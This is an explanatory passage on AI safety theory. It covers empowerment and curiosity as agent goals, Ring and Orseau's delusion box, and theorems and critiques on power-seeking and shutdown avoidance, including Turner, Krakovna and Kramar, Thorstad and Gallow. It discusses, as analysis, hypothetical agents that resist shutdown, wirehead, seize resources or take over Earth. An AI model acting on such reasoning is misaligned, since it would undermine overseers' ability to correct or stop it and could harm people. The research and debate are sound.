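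The reward has serious weaknesses as a guide to learning, however. An agent can't tell how much control it has until it has learned to predict the results of its actions. Salge and colleagues say their measure isn't designed for exploration. An agent that knows little about the world but has plenty of options where it is has no reason to explore. The measure also fails when the goal is somewhere with few options. A miner who maximised empowerment would avoid narrow tunnels, even if one of them contained gold.

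Some control is also worthless. A dial with a million positions, each a hair's breadth apart, offers almost 20 bits, but choosing among them gains nothing if neighbouring positions are equally good for every purpose. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that this is a general problem. They show that highly empowered states are central ones, like a mountain peak with trails leading down on every side. In worlds with a limited number of separate states, being in such a place guarantees some ability to adapt to a task that comes up later, as long as the possible tasks don't favour some outcomes over others. In worlds that vary continuously, as the physical world does, an agent can have as much empowerment as you like and almost no ability to adapt. (Alex Turner's measure of power avoids this by asking how well an agent could do at many possible goals, not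 how many outcomes it could tell apart.)

Under one version of the training method, the four-legged robot learned tiny movements that the guessing network could tell apart, so its measured control rose while its behaviour stayed useless. Designers had to choose carefully what to measure before the robot did anything interesting, which counts against the idea that a general drive for control is enough to produce intelligence.

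### Two pendulums and a flock

An agent alone in a maze can gain control without taking it from anyone. Salge and colleagues describe earlier simulations with several agents. In some situations, one agent could gain control only at another's expense, while in others all the agents did well by acting in their own interest.

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, worked out how to calculate empowerment when agents interfere with one another. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that obscures the effects of its own. In the simplest case, with one action and one sensor reading, the formula is:

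E = ½ log₂(1 + signal / noise)

If an agent's own pushes produce a signal of 15 against a background noise of 1, it has ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits of control. If a neighbour's pushes raise the noise to 5, the agent has ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, so the neighbour has unintentionally halved the agent's control. Because each agent's best plan depends on the others' plans, the computer updates them in turn until no agent could do better by changing its plan alone.

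The first experiment uses two pendulums side by side, with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum's hinge and sense only that pendulum's angle. It looks 1.3 seconds ahead and acts to increase its control over the angle. An agent has the most control when its pendulum is balanced upright, because a small push there can send the pendulum a long way in either direction.

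When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could rise together. Each usually had less control this way than a dominant pendulum has, so the agents cooperated only when neither was strong enough to dominate the other. When both were too weak, neither swung upright.

Then the researchers changed only the right-hand agent's aim, so that it acted to increase the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The pendulums, the tendon and the formula stayed the same. The left-hand agent reached the upright position in many cases where it had been too weak to do so by itself, and more often when its helper was stronger.

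The stronger pendulum has none of the evolutionary history that LeCun blamed for dominance in primates. The formula for its reward has no term for rank or rivalry, and its neighbour enters only as noise, yet it ends up holding that neighbour down. This shows that a drive for control over one's own future can produce dominance over others without any drive to dominate. The result doesn't refute LeCun, who was talking about machines with ordinary goals rather than a reward for control.

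The second experiment simulates a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed on a flat surface. A standard rule turns each agent towards the average direction of its neighbours, and Shah and his colleagues also let each agent steer itself. Each agent senses only its own heading. The researchers measured agreement by averaging the headings as arrows of length 1 and taking the length of the result, which is 1 if all the agents are going the same way and 0 if half are going east and half west.

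Without steering, the flock soon aligned in one direction and the measure approached 1. The agents' empowerment fell steadily as they aligned, because an agent has little control over its own direction when the crowd around it is all turning one way. When each agent steered to protect its empowerment, the measure stayed near 0, but the flock stayed together and settled into a band of two streams travelling in opposite directions.

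In a variation with 100 agents, all but one acted to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader gained control and moved against the rest of the flock, which lined up together. Shah and colleagues comment that the group gave up its own freedom of direction so that the leader could be different. Giving one agent more control can therefore reduce everyone else's.

These results depend on what the agents sense. In a 2019 study by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, simulated agents kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible. They flocked together and lined up, the opposite of what happened when agents protected control over their headings. A drive for control therefore doesn't always make agents resist consensus. The experiments also don't test whether such a drive helps with learning, because none of the agents learned. They calculated their empowerment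 from equations governing their world that the researchers had supplied.

### Do people seek empowerment?

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues looked for the same motive in people. They analysed records from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game that starts with water, fire, earth and air. Players combine two things at a time to try to make a third. Fire and earth make lava, and a long chain of combinations leads to a human. The game has 720 things to make, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything, or about 1 in 75.

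The researchers defined an item's empowerment as the number of new items that players can make from it. Players can make 83 items from a human, including love and a hacker, but only a UFO from an alien. This count is simpler than the full formula, which measures empowerment in bits, but the idea is the same.

Players were more likely to use a new item straight away if it had more uses, and more likely to keep playing after making items with many uses. Success in making something, by itself, made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after a success. Players' choices best fit a mixture of motives, including a preference for items they had rarely tried. In a follow-up experiment without meaningful item names, players could no longer guess what might combine with what, and their preference for empowering items disappeared.

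With so many players, these patterns are unlikely to be flukes, but they don't show that people value options for their own sake. The goal of the game is to discover things, and a player who wants to discover as many as possible should prefer a versatile item, such as a human, to a less versatile one, such as an alien. The follow-up experiment fits this explanation too, because a player who can't guess what an item is for can't plan with it. To separate the two explanations, Brändle and colleagues would need to test whether players still collect versatile items after they stop caring about discoveries.

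Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, made a much broader claim in 2022, that a drive for empowerment explains most of what people learn and value. He argued that evolution selects for reproduction, but people reproduce decades after birth, too late for it to guide a baby's learning. Babies therefore need a nearer goal that will help with almost anything later, and having options is the obvious candidate. Cannell thinks the pursuit of knowledge, wealth and status grows out of this drive, as does much of what people call fun. His main exceptions are sex and the love and empathy people feel for family and friends. He also proposed that a safe AI could work to increase people's empowerment instead of its own.

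Cannell's account of status is a detailed example of the theory. Babies first learn to control their arms and legs. They soon discover that their parents' beliefs and moods strongly affect what happens to them, so they learn to influence those too. On this account, children don't need an innate desire for status, because a general drive for control will lead them to develop one.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied that a baby can't work out what will give it more options later, and even adults often can't. Lock picks might be useful in a city, but on a remote mountain they are just extra weight. Newborn bats keep flapping their wings long before they can fly, while newborn humans don't flap their arms, though flapping would help neither at the time. Byrnes thinks evolution built in particular urges, such as flapping in bats and standing and grasping in people,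 because they had helped earlier generations.

Cannell answered that an animal doesn't need to calculate far ahead, only to estimate its options from what it knows now. Simulated agents that maximise options do learn to balance and walk. A bat's wings are good for flapping and a baby's short arms for flailing. He also described a chasing game between his dog and cat. The dog often wins and pins the cat, which leaves the cat with no options, so it has learned to keep escape routes open.

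That explains well why the cat runs, but Byrnes asked why it plays at all. The two animals could ignore each other and lie on the couch, where neither would risk getting pinned. Young animals play-fight even if they have never seen a real fight, so they can't have learned from real fights that the skills are useful. Byrnes's argument seems stronger, because a theory that relies only on what an animal currently knows can't easily explain why it practices for something it has never encountered.

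They also disagree about evidence from genes. Byrnes believes that some people care about status much more than others, and that the difference depends partly on genes but hardly at all on upbringing. This would be strange if people sought status only because they had learned how useful it was. Cannell replied that genes could set the balance between curiosity and the desire for control, which would make some children more interested in the world and others more interested in their standing. That is possible, but every such adjustable setting takes away some of the simplicity that was the theory's main attraction.

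Byrnes also objects that the word "empowerment" explains too little. Fear of heights helps people keep their options open by stopping them from falling off cliffs, but one could equally say that it helps them have children, and neither description explains how the fear works or where it comes from. He adds that a rough substitute for empowerment can lead people away from empowerment itself when their surroundings change.

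A reader of their exchange raised a simpler problem. A button that gave you a hundred new ways to be tortured, each available whenever you chose, would increase your empowerment according to the formula, but nobody would want to press it. People value options mainly for the good things they might lead to, and something other than empowerment has to determine which things are good.

Cannell accepts that people have other drives. When Byrnes guessed that a full description of them would run to thousands of lines of code, Cannell said that sounded reasonable. They disagree about how much a general drive for control contributes to learning. If Byrnes is right, many narrower urges help children become capable learners, and some of those urges, like hunger, subside once satisfied.

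## Whether a purely curious agent would be safe

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed to make its systems safe by making them "maximally curious", so that they try to understand the universe. He preferred this to writing moral rules into an AI, because people disagree about whose morality it should follow. He predicted that a curious AI would be "pro-humanity" (Fortune, 2023), arguing that a world with people in it is more interesting than one without, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars.

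Musk still holds this view. In February 2026 he told Patel that an AI can't understand the universe unless it is curious and continues to exist, so his plan openly gives the AI a reason to preserve itself. He doesn't expect people to stay in charge of machines far more intelligent than them, so he relies on the AI's curiosity to protect them. In October, according to a Chinese version of the interview in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he compared our likely position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve.

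### Scott Alexander's objections

The blogger Scott Alexander replied within a week in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argued that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer to compare them with the other half, or lose interest in happy people once it understood them. It might also dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and run simulations, which could take fewer resources than keeping the rest alive.

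Patel raised the related problem in his interview that even if people are more interesting than rocks, an AI could turn the same atoms into something more interesting still. Musk answered that getting rid of humanity would yield only a few more robots, much like the ones the AI already had, and would prevent it from seeing how humanity developed.

This answer is better than it may seem, because Earth has only about 0.2% of the mass of the solar system's planets, and an AI that could use the others would give up little by leaving it alone. But the argument only gives the AI a reason to keep some people somewhere, and they might have no more freedom than the chimpanzees in the reserve. Unlike rocks, people can also interfere with an AI's research or switch it off.

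Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to train an AI to have exactly the right kind of curiosity. Suppose engineers reward an AI for exploring, and it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned to want certainty about every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system. Or it might prefer random noise to people because noise is more complex, much like the game-playing agents that got stuck on unpredictable events. Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

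*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites a failure of xAI's chatbot, Grok, as evidence for this objection. xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The incident shows how hard it is to control a model's character through instructions, but it is weak evidence about curiosity because Grok was never a purely curious agent.

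### AIXI, an ideal learner

Theorists have studied what an idealised, purely curious agent would do. They usually start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of a reward-maximising agent with unlimited computing power.

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. A 3-bit program gets 1/8, for example, and a 5-bit program gets 1/32. After each observation, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced something different. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining programs, taking into account what it would learn and do afterwards.

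Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to run infinitely many programs. It is still useful because it rules out limited intelligence as an explanation. If AIXI does something foolish or dangerous, the cause must be its goal or its starting beliefs.

AIXI explores only to get more reward, as the coffee robot did when it tried a new machine. If its starting weights strongly favour worlds in which opening a certain door brings disaster, it will never open the door and so never find out whether it was wrong. *AIXIjs* (2017) notes that a learner that only watches can overcome such a bias with enough data, whereas AIXI may not, because its own choices determine what it sees. This is a good argument for making a learner explore more than reward-seeking alone would make it, though that doesn't require giving it a desire for knowledge.

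### An agent that values only knowledge

In 2011 Laurent Orseau defined a knowledge-seeking agent, which plans as AIXI does but ignores reward. It tries to make observations that narrow down its hypotheses about the world. A version from 2014 measures what it learns in bits:

gain = sum of w_after × log₂(w_after / w_before)

The sum covers all the hypotheses, and w is the weight of each one before or after the observation. Suppose a lamp flickers and the agent has four equally likely explanations, each with a weight of 1/4. A test rules out two of them, so the other two rise to 1/2. Each contributes 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, for a total gain of 1 bit. A second test that leaves only one explanation adds another bit, after which the agent has no reason to study the lamp.

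Orseau's 2011 versions instead valued observations that the agent had thought unlikely. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), such agents also behave like knowledge-seekers in a world without randomness. In a world with randomness, they can get stuck on noise, like the agents rewarded for prediction errors, but the 2014 agent avoids this problem.

An agent can have infinitely many hypotheses and still have only a finite amount to learn. If their starting probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, finding the true one gives the agent 1 bit of information half the time, 2 bits a quarter of the time, and so on, which averages 2 bits. The agent can't expect to gain more than that in its whole existence. But if the starting probabilities shrink slowly enough, the average is infinite.

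### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, also published in 2011, Ring and Orseau imagined giving four ideal agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses.

| Agent | What it tries to get | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-seeking | High reward signals | Yes, to set every signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
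| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that narrow down its hypotheses | No, because they would tell it nothing about the world |

The box works on the first three agents because their goals concern only what they observe. A knowledge-seeker might try the box to find out what it does, but has no reason to keep using it.

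Curiosity is one protection against the delusion box. Hibbard, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, recommends another, which is to have the agent judge outcomes by its model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that wants there to be coffee in the kitchen then gains nothing by showing itself a picture of coffee. The model has to be accurate, but an agent with an inaccurate one has more basic problems, as in Hibbard's example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

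Ring and Orseau also considered a world that could change the agents' own code. They concluded that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeker would behave exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Because the box gives the reward-seeker the maximum reward at every step, the agent can lose reward only if something changes its code or takes away the box. So an agent that has shut itself off from the world can still have a strong reason to defend itself.

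These are theoretical arguments about ideal agents, not experiments. They support Musk's view that a curious AI would stay interested in the real world. But such an AI may also want to use everything around it for experiments, and so could be more disruptive than a reward-seeker, which needs only to protect its box.

### Exploring everything, including the dangers

Exploration can also be dangerous for the agent itself. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that are guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run in any computable environment. "Optimally" means as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent stuck at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

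AIXI isn't guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal, but an agent called Inq is, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq maximises reward but sometimes explores instead. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), it is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

Cohen and colleagues prove that such agents end up either destroyed or incapacitated. The argument goes roughly like this:

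1. However useless an action has been so far, there is a computable world in which it will bring a large reward next time.
2. An agent that is guaranteed to succeed in every such world can never stop testing the action for good.
3. If each test has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it will eventually be unlucky. With a 1% chance each time, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tests and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.
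4. The only way to avoid this is to lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, and compare it to a psychiatric hospital keeping pens away from its patients.

The proof assumes that the agent never reaches a "heaven" where rewards stay close to the maximum forever, because an agent there could safely stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues say the result holds even without this assumption for all existing agents with the guarantee.

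Besides the agent's own destruction, the theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's observations, which could include the release of a dangerous virus. In the long run, the agent either causes the event or loses any real chance of causing it.

Inq explores less and less as it runs out of things to learn, but it never stops. Suppose an expedition at step n would teach it 1/n bits, and it sets out with probability 1/n. It then learns 1/n² bits on average, which adds up to about 1.64 bits over all steps. But the expected number of expeditions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so an agent with a finite amount to learn can go on taking risks forever.

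The danger doesn't depend on valuing knowledge, either. The theorem also covers an agent that uses Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acting for a while as if it were true. This resembles the fleet of "fanatics" that Gwern Branwen suggested as a substitute for curiosity. The agent places no value on information, yet it explores enough to achieve a slightly weaker form of long-run optimality.

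The theorem has limited practical force, because no real system is guaranteed to succeed in every computable world, and the proof doesn't establish how soon disaster would come. Still, it is a strong argument against demanding such a guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest agent, Mentee, which defers to a mentor when Mentee expects to learn a lot from exploring. Over time, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. In a small simulated world with real dangers and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the agents that explored for themselves.

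### Does ideal learning lead to a desire for control?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that agents like AIXI maximise empowerment, the measure of control from the previous section, and that even curiosity could therefore lead them to seek power.

Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, which avoids AIXI's impossible search through every future by predicting its own actions. It keeps a weighted mixture of possible policies, ζ, and learns which of them best describe what it does. Over time, its behaviour approaches that of the ideal policy, π*. The gap between the two is their divergence:

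D = sum of π* × log₂(π* / ζ)

The sum is over the available actions. If the ideal policy goes left 90% of the time and the mixture goes left 50% of the time, then D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits. If the two give every action the same probability, D is zero.

Hayashi and Takahashi connect this gap to empowerment in four steps:

1. To calculate empowerment, one needs to know how likely it is that a particular series of actions led to a particular outcome. This is usually too hard to compute, so researchers use a guess. The resulting estimate is called variational empowerment.
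2. The estimate equals the true empowerment minus the average error of the guess.
3. Hayashi and Takahashi use the mixture ζ as the guess and the ideal policy π* as the correct answer. The error is then D, added up over the steps, so the estimate equals empowerment minus D.
4. As Self-AIXI learns, D falls to zero. They conclude that the agent has maximised variational empowerment, and that AIXI, which Self-AIXI comes to resemble, maximises empowerment too.

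The conclusion doesn't follow, because a better guess makes the estimate more accurate without giving the agent any more control. The robot in the corner of a grid has 1.58 bits of empowerment one step ahead. As D falls from 0.53 to zero, the estimate rises from 1.05 bits to 1.58, but the robot hasn't moved. It would have 2.32 bits on the open floor, but nothing in the derivation gives it a reason to go there.

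The third step also has a problem. Suppose the agent in the light switch example turns the light on or off, each with probability 1/2. Someone who then sees that the light is on knows which action the agent took, so the probability of that action is now 1. Empowerment comes from the ratio of the second probability to the first: log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. But a policy gives only the probability before the outcome. Using it for both probabilities gives log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/2) = 0, as if the agent had no control over the light.

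Hayashi and Takahashi modify Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions by adding a term that compares the two policies. The term doesn't reward having more options. The original Self-AIXI doesn't have this term and still approaches AIXI's performance, so the agent doesn't need a drive for control to become an ideal learner.

They also give an example that doesn't depend on the derivation, in which an agent must choose between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. They say that an agent interested only in reward might not care which it chooses, while an empowerment-seeker would choose more control because it might discover valuable strategies there. But a far-sighted reward-seeker would want to discover those strategies too, so this is a case of instrumental convergence. A knowledge-seeker might choose the region with less control if it had more to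 learn there. For example, it would learn nothing more from the remote control with 100 buttons once the pictures were familiar.

Even so, Hayashi and Takahashi may be right to warn that an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity could seek power, because it would need equipment for its experiments.

### When curiosity needs resources, and when it runs out

Suppose a curious AI learns b bits per step by watching a garden. It could dig up the garden and spend 50 steps building a telescope there, which would then provide c bits per step. If both would go on providing information indefinitely, the AI should build the telescope when:

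c × γ⁵⁰ > b

An impatient AI with a discount factor γ of 0.9 will destroy the garden only if the telescope provides about 194 times as much information per step, so it will usually leave an interesting garden alone. For a patient AI with γ at 0.999, 5% more information is enough.

People would be in the same position as the garden if the AI wanted their land or energy for its research. Musk's reply to Patel works best if the AI can build its telescope just as quickly somewhere else, because then it can study both. If Earth is the easiest place to build, the AI has a reason to take it over.

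A knowledge-seeker also has a reason to avoid being switched off, but this reason weakens as it learns. If it has 2 bits left to learn, it loses at most 2 bits by being shut down, and once it has finished learning, it loses nothing. The robot that values control always has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would lose that control.

How long an agent stays curious depends mostly on the question it is trying to answer. The system looking for a drug's toxic dose needed only 10 cheap tests. Musk's AI would try to understand the universe, which might require enormous experiments and could take longer than humanity has existed. It might still run out of things to learn about people much sooner, and then Musk's reason for it to keep them would no longer apply.

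## Power as a means to almost any goal

A curious AI might dig up a garden to build a telescope without caring about land at all. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued, in *The Basic AI Drives*, that machines with almost any goal may likewise seek resources they don't value for their own sake. One of his examples was a chess-playing robot, which more computing power would help to win and which can't win while it is off. He thought the robot would try to acquire resources and protect itself unless its designers took precautions, even though nobody designed it to do either.

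Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but the robot wants computing power only because it wants to win at chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea in general form in 2012. He held that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. But he also held that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that most of these can count as forms of power.

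LeCun and Zador thought worries about power-seeking machines projected human instincts onto them. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. Their agents have no instincts and follow an optimal plan for collecting the rewards assigned to each state.

### A measure of power

Turner and his colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they imagine giving the agent many different reward functions, one after another, and ask how well it could do with each:

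POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for state s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step.

Suppose an agent must choose between a dead end, A, where it will stay forever, and a junction, from which it can go on to C or D and stay there. Each place has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others. In the dead end, the agent collects A's reward at every step, which averages 1/2. At the junction, it can pick whichever of C and D has the higher reward, and that higher reward averages 2/3. So the dead end has a POWER of 1/2 and the junction has a POWER of 2/3.

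The discount factor does not affect these two figures. If γ is 0.9 and the better place gives a reward of 0.8 per step, the agent's discounted future reward from the junction is 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 7.2, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.8 again.

A very patient agent can ignore the single step it spends at the junction and head for whichever of A, C and D has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes to the junction 2/3 of the time. With 99 places beyond the junction instead of two, it would go there 99% of the time.

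Less patient agents are less likely to choose the junction. An agent compares A's reward with (1 − γ) × the junction's reward + γ × the larger of C's and D's rewards, so its chance of choosing the junction is 1/2 + γ/6. That is 65% when γ is 0.9, and 50% when γ is 0 and only the next reward counts.

None of these agents values the junction for the choice it offers. Once an agent moves on to C, it can never reach D, and its POWER falls back to 1/2. An agent rewarded for empowerment would lose its reward by making the same move. POWER is a measure for an outside observer, whereas empowerment can be an agent's goal.

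The two measures also rank situations differently. Empowerment is calculated over a fixed number of steps, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which its value depends on whether that number is odd or even. POWER uses the agent's discount factor and converges to one value as the agent becomes more patient.

### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of 2/3 depends on drawing every reward from the same distribution. The theorems need less than that. Take any three different rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to A, C and D in every possible way:

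| Reward at A | Reward at C | Reward at D | Where a patient agent goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dead end |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dead end |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Junction |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Junction |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Junction |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Junction |

Whenever A is best, swapping its reward with either C's or D's makes the junction best. The reverse doesn't hold, because there is only one A. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit, and they say that something is true for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true at least as often as it is false.

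"Most" therefore means most arrangements of rewards, regardless of how often people would choose each one. A designer who always put the largest reward at A would get an agent that always went to the dead end. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its results mainly to shutdown, which it models as a single dead end. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on one final screen, while one who survives can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score. The proof covers perfectly patient agents, which maximise their average reward over an endless future.

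Turner and colleagues prove with a small counterexample that the result is not true by definition, even though power is the ability to get what one wants. In their example, one route leads to a hub from which the agent can reach three destinations, while another leads more directly to two of them. The hub has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two destinations on the direct route.

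POWER also assumes that the agent knows everything about its situation. By this measure, anyone buying a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues suggest a version for limited agents that counts only the plans those agents know how to find.

They also conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They don't prove this, and their model includes no other agents who could lose resources.

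### Agents that make mistakes

No real system plans perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaces the assumption of perfect planning with a much weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as swapping two rewards, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

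Suppose a clumsy agent goes to its favourite of A, C and D only 60% of the time and to each of the others 20% of the time. It passes through the junction 40% of the time if its favourite is A, and 80% of the time if its favourite is C or D. The junction is still the more likely choice in four of the six arrangements, as it was for the perfect planner. More generally, if each setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that favour the larger one, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set.

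A program isn't retargetable if it goes to A whatever the rewards, or if it is too weak to find the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of DQN, a game-playing program from 2015 that never got out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Rewarding it for treasure in other rooms could not change where it went, because it never found that treasure.

They infer that better learning algorithms are more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. This seems right, because people want an assistant that can do whatever they ask, and such an assistant is retargetable by design. But we can learn from an agent's retargetability how it would behave under other settings without learning which setting it has.

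### Agents that learn a goal in training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that training shapes an agent's goals, so they consider only goals that would have produced the behaviour seen in training. They call these goals the training-compatible goal set.

An experiment with the computer game CoinRun shows why this set can contain more than one goal. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit the training perfectly. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

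Krakovna and Kramar then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. Their argument has four steps:

1. Neither the shutdown state nor any state the agent can now reach appeared in training, so training gave no information about how much it values them.
2. Take a compatible goal that favours shutdown, and swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for some state the agent can visit again and again.
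3. The new goal fits the training just as well, but it favours carrying on, because the agent collects the large reward repeatedly instead of once.
4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n goals that don't. The agent therefore avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 75% if n is 3 and 99% if n is 99.

A state counts towards n only if the agent's discount factor, γ, is high enough. Suppose the agent can reach a room in five steps and return every five steps after that. With γ at 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 0.9⁴ ÷ (1 − 0.9⁵) = 1.60. The room counts because this is more than the single visit the agent could make to the shutdown state. With γ at 0.8, the discounted number of visits is only 0.61, so the room does not count.

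The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. Without this assumption, an agent would have a good reason to shut down if every other state it could reach had a negative reward.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that the agent is equally likely to learn any compatible goal. Nothing in the mathematics supports this, and Krakovna and Kramar present it as a simplification. The second is that shutdown never came up in training. If developers include shutdown in training and reward the agent for accepting it, step 2 fails, because the swap would change how the agent behaved in training. Developers would still have to check that the agent accepts shutdown in situations unlike those it trained on, and CoinRun is a reason not to assume that it will.

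### Useful, worth pursuing, worth any price

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who fear power-seeking AI slide between claims of very different strength. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

- Goal Realization: having certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
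- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people who pursue money or influence want to rule the world.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that even for an agent with no scruples, it can be irrational to pursue something that would be useful to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational if it stopped to acquire resources, because that would delay the milk.

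Stuart Russell's coffee robot has an equally modest goal, but it disables a person because that is a quick way to stay switched on. It is much harder to see why either robot would disempower humanity for the sake of a drink.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a state may seek power without wiping out all its competitors, partly because it may care at least a little about people abroad.

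Thorstad's distinction seriously weakens the argument from the theorems. At most, they show that an agent would resist shutdown. That would explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. To explain that, one would also have to show that disempowering people is the best way to avoid shutdown, and that the agent cares more about avoiding shutdown than about anything it would destroy in the process.

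His bank example is less reassuring, because it relies on his other values to hold him back. An AI with one goal and no scruples would have nothing to weigh against the money except the risk of getting caught. The argument therefore depends on whether trained systems have several values that restrain one another, and whether those values survive when the stakes are high.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom's argument depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. The obvious answer is raising the probability of achieving it, but philosophers have proposed others.

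### Counting sheep

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. Suppose engineers add a place called Dreamland, made up of many connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, each a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If the original choice had three final places (A, C and D) and Dreamland adds 97 more, then Dreamland contains the best place for 97% of randomly drawn goals. The theorems would then imply that most patient agents would go in and stay there, where they would pose no danger.

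One reply is that a clever agent would surely notice that counting one flock of sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad agrees, but points out that if 97 states can be worth no more than one, then counting states can't show that agents will avoid shutdown either.

Figures like 2/3 or 99% depend on how finely someone has divided up the world, which is a good reason not to take them literally. This doesn't refute Omohundro's more ordinary point. A chess robot can't play when it is off, however many states the model contains, and it can't play in Dreamland either. In both cases, the robot would have reason to avoid that state if its goal concerned something outside it.

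### What random goals predict

Gallow uses only decision theory, without counting states, to study the choices of Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two acts, with no further choices to come, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between dying and surviving.

But Sia does have three biases. The most surprising is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many outcomes, its expected value is an average of many random desires, which tends to be middling. An act with only one possible outcome is more often the best or the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%, so the bias is modest. It might even make Sia less likely to choose survival, because a powerful new agent probably makes the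 future less predictable by surviving.

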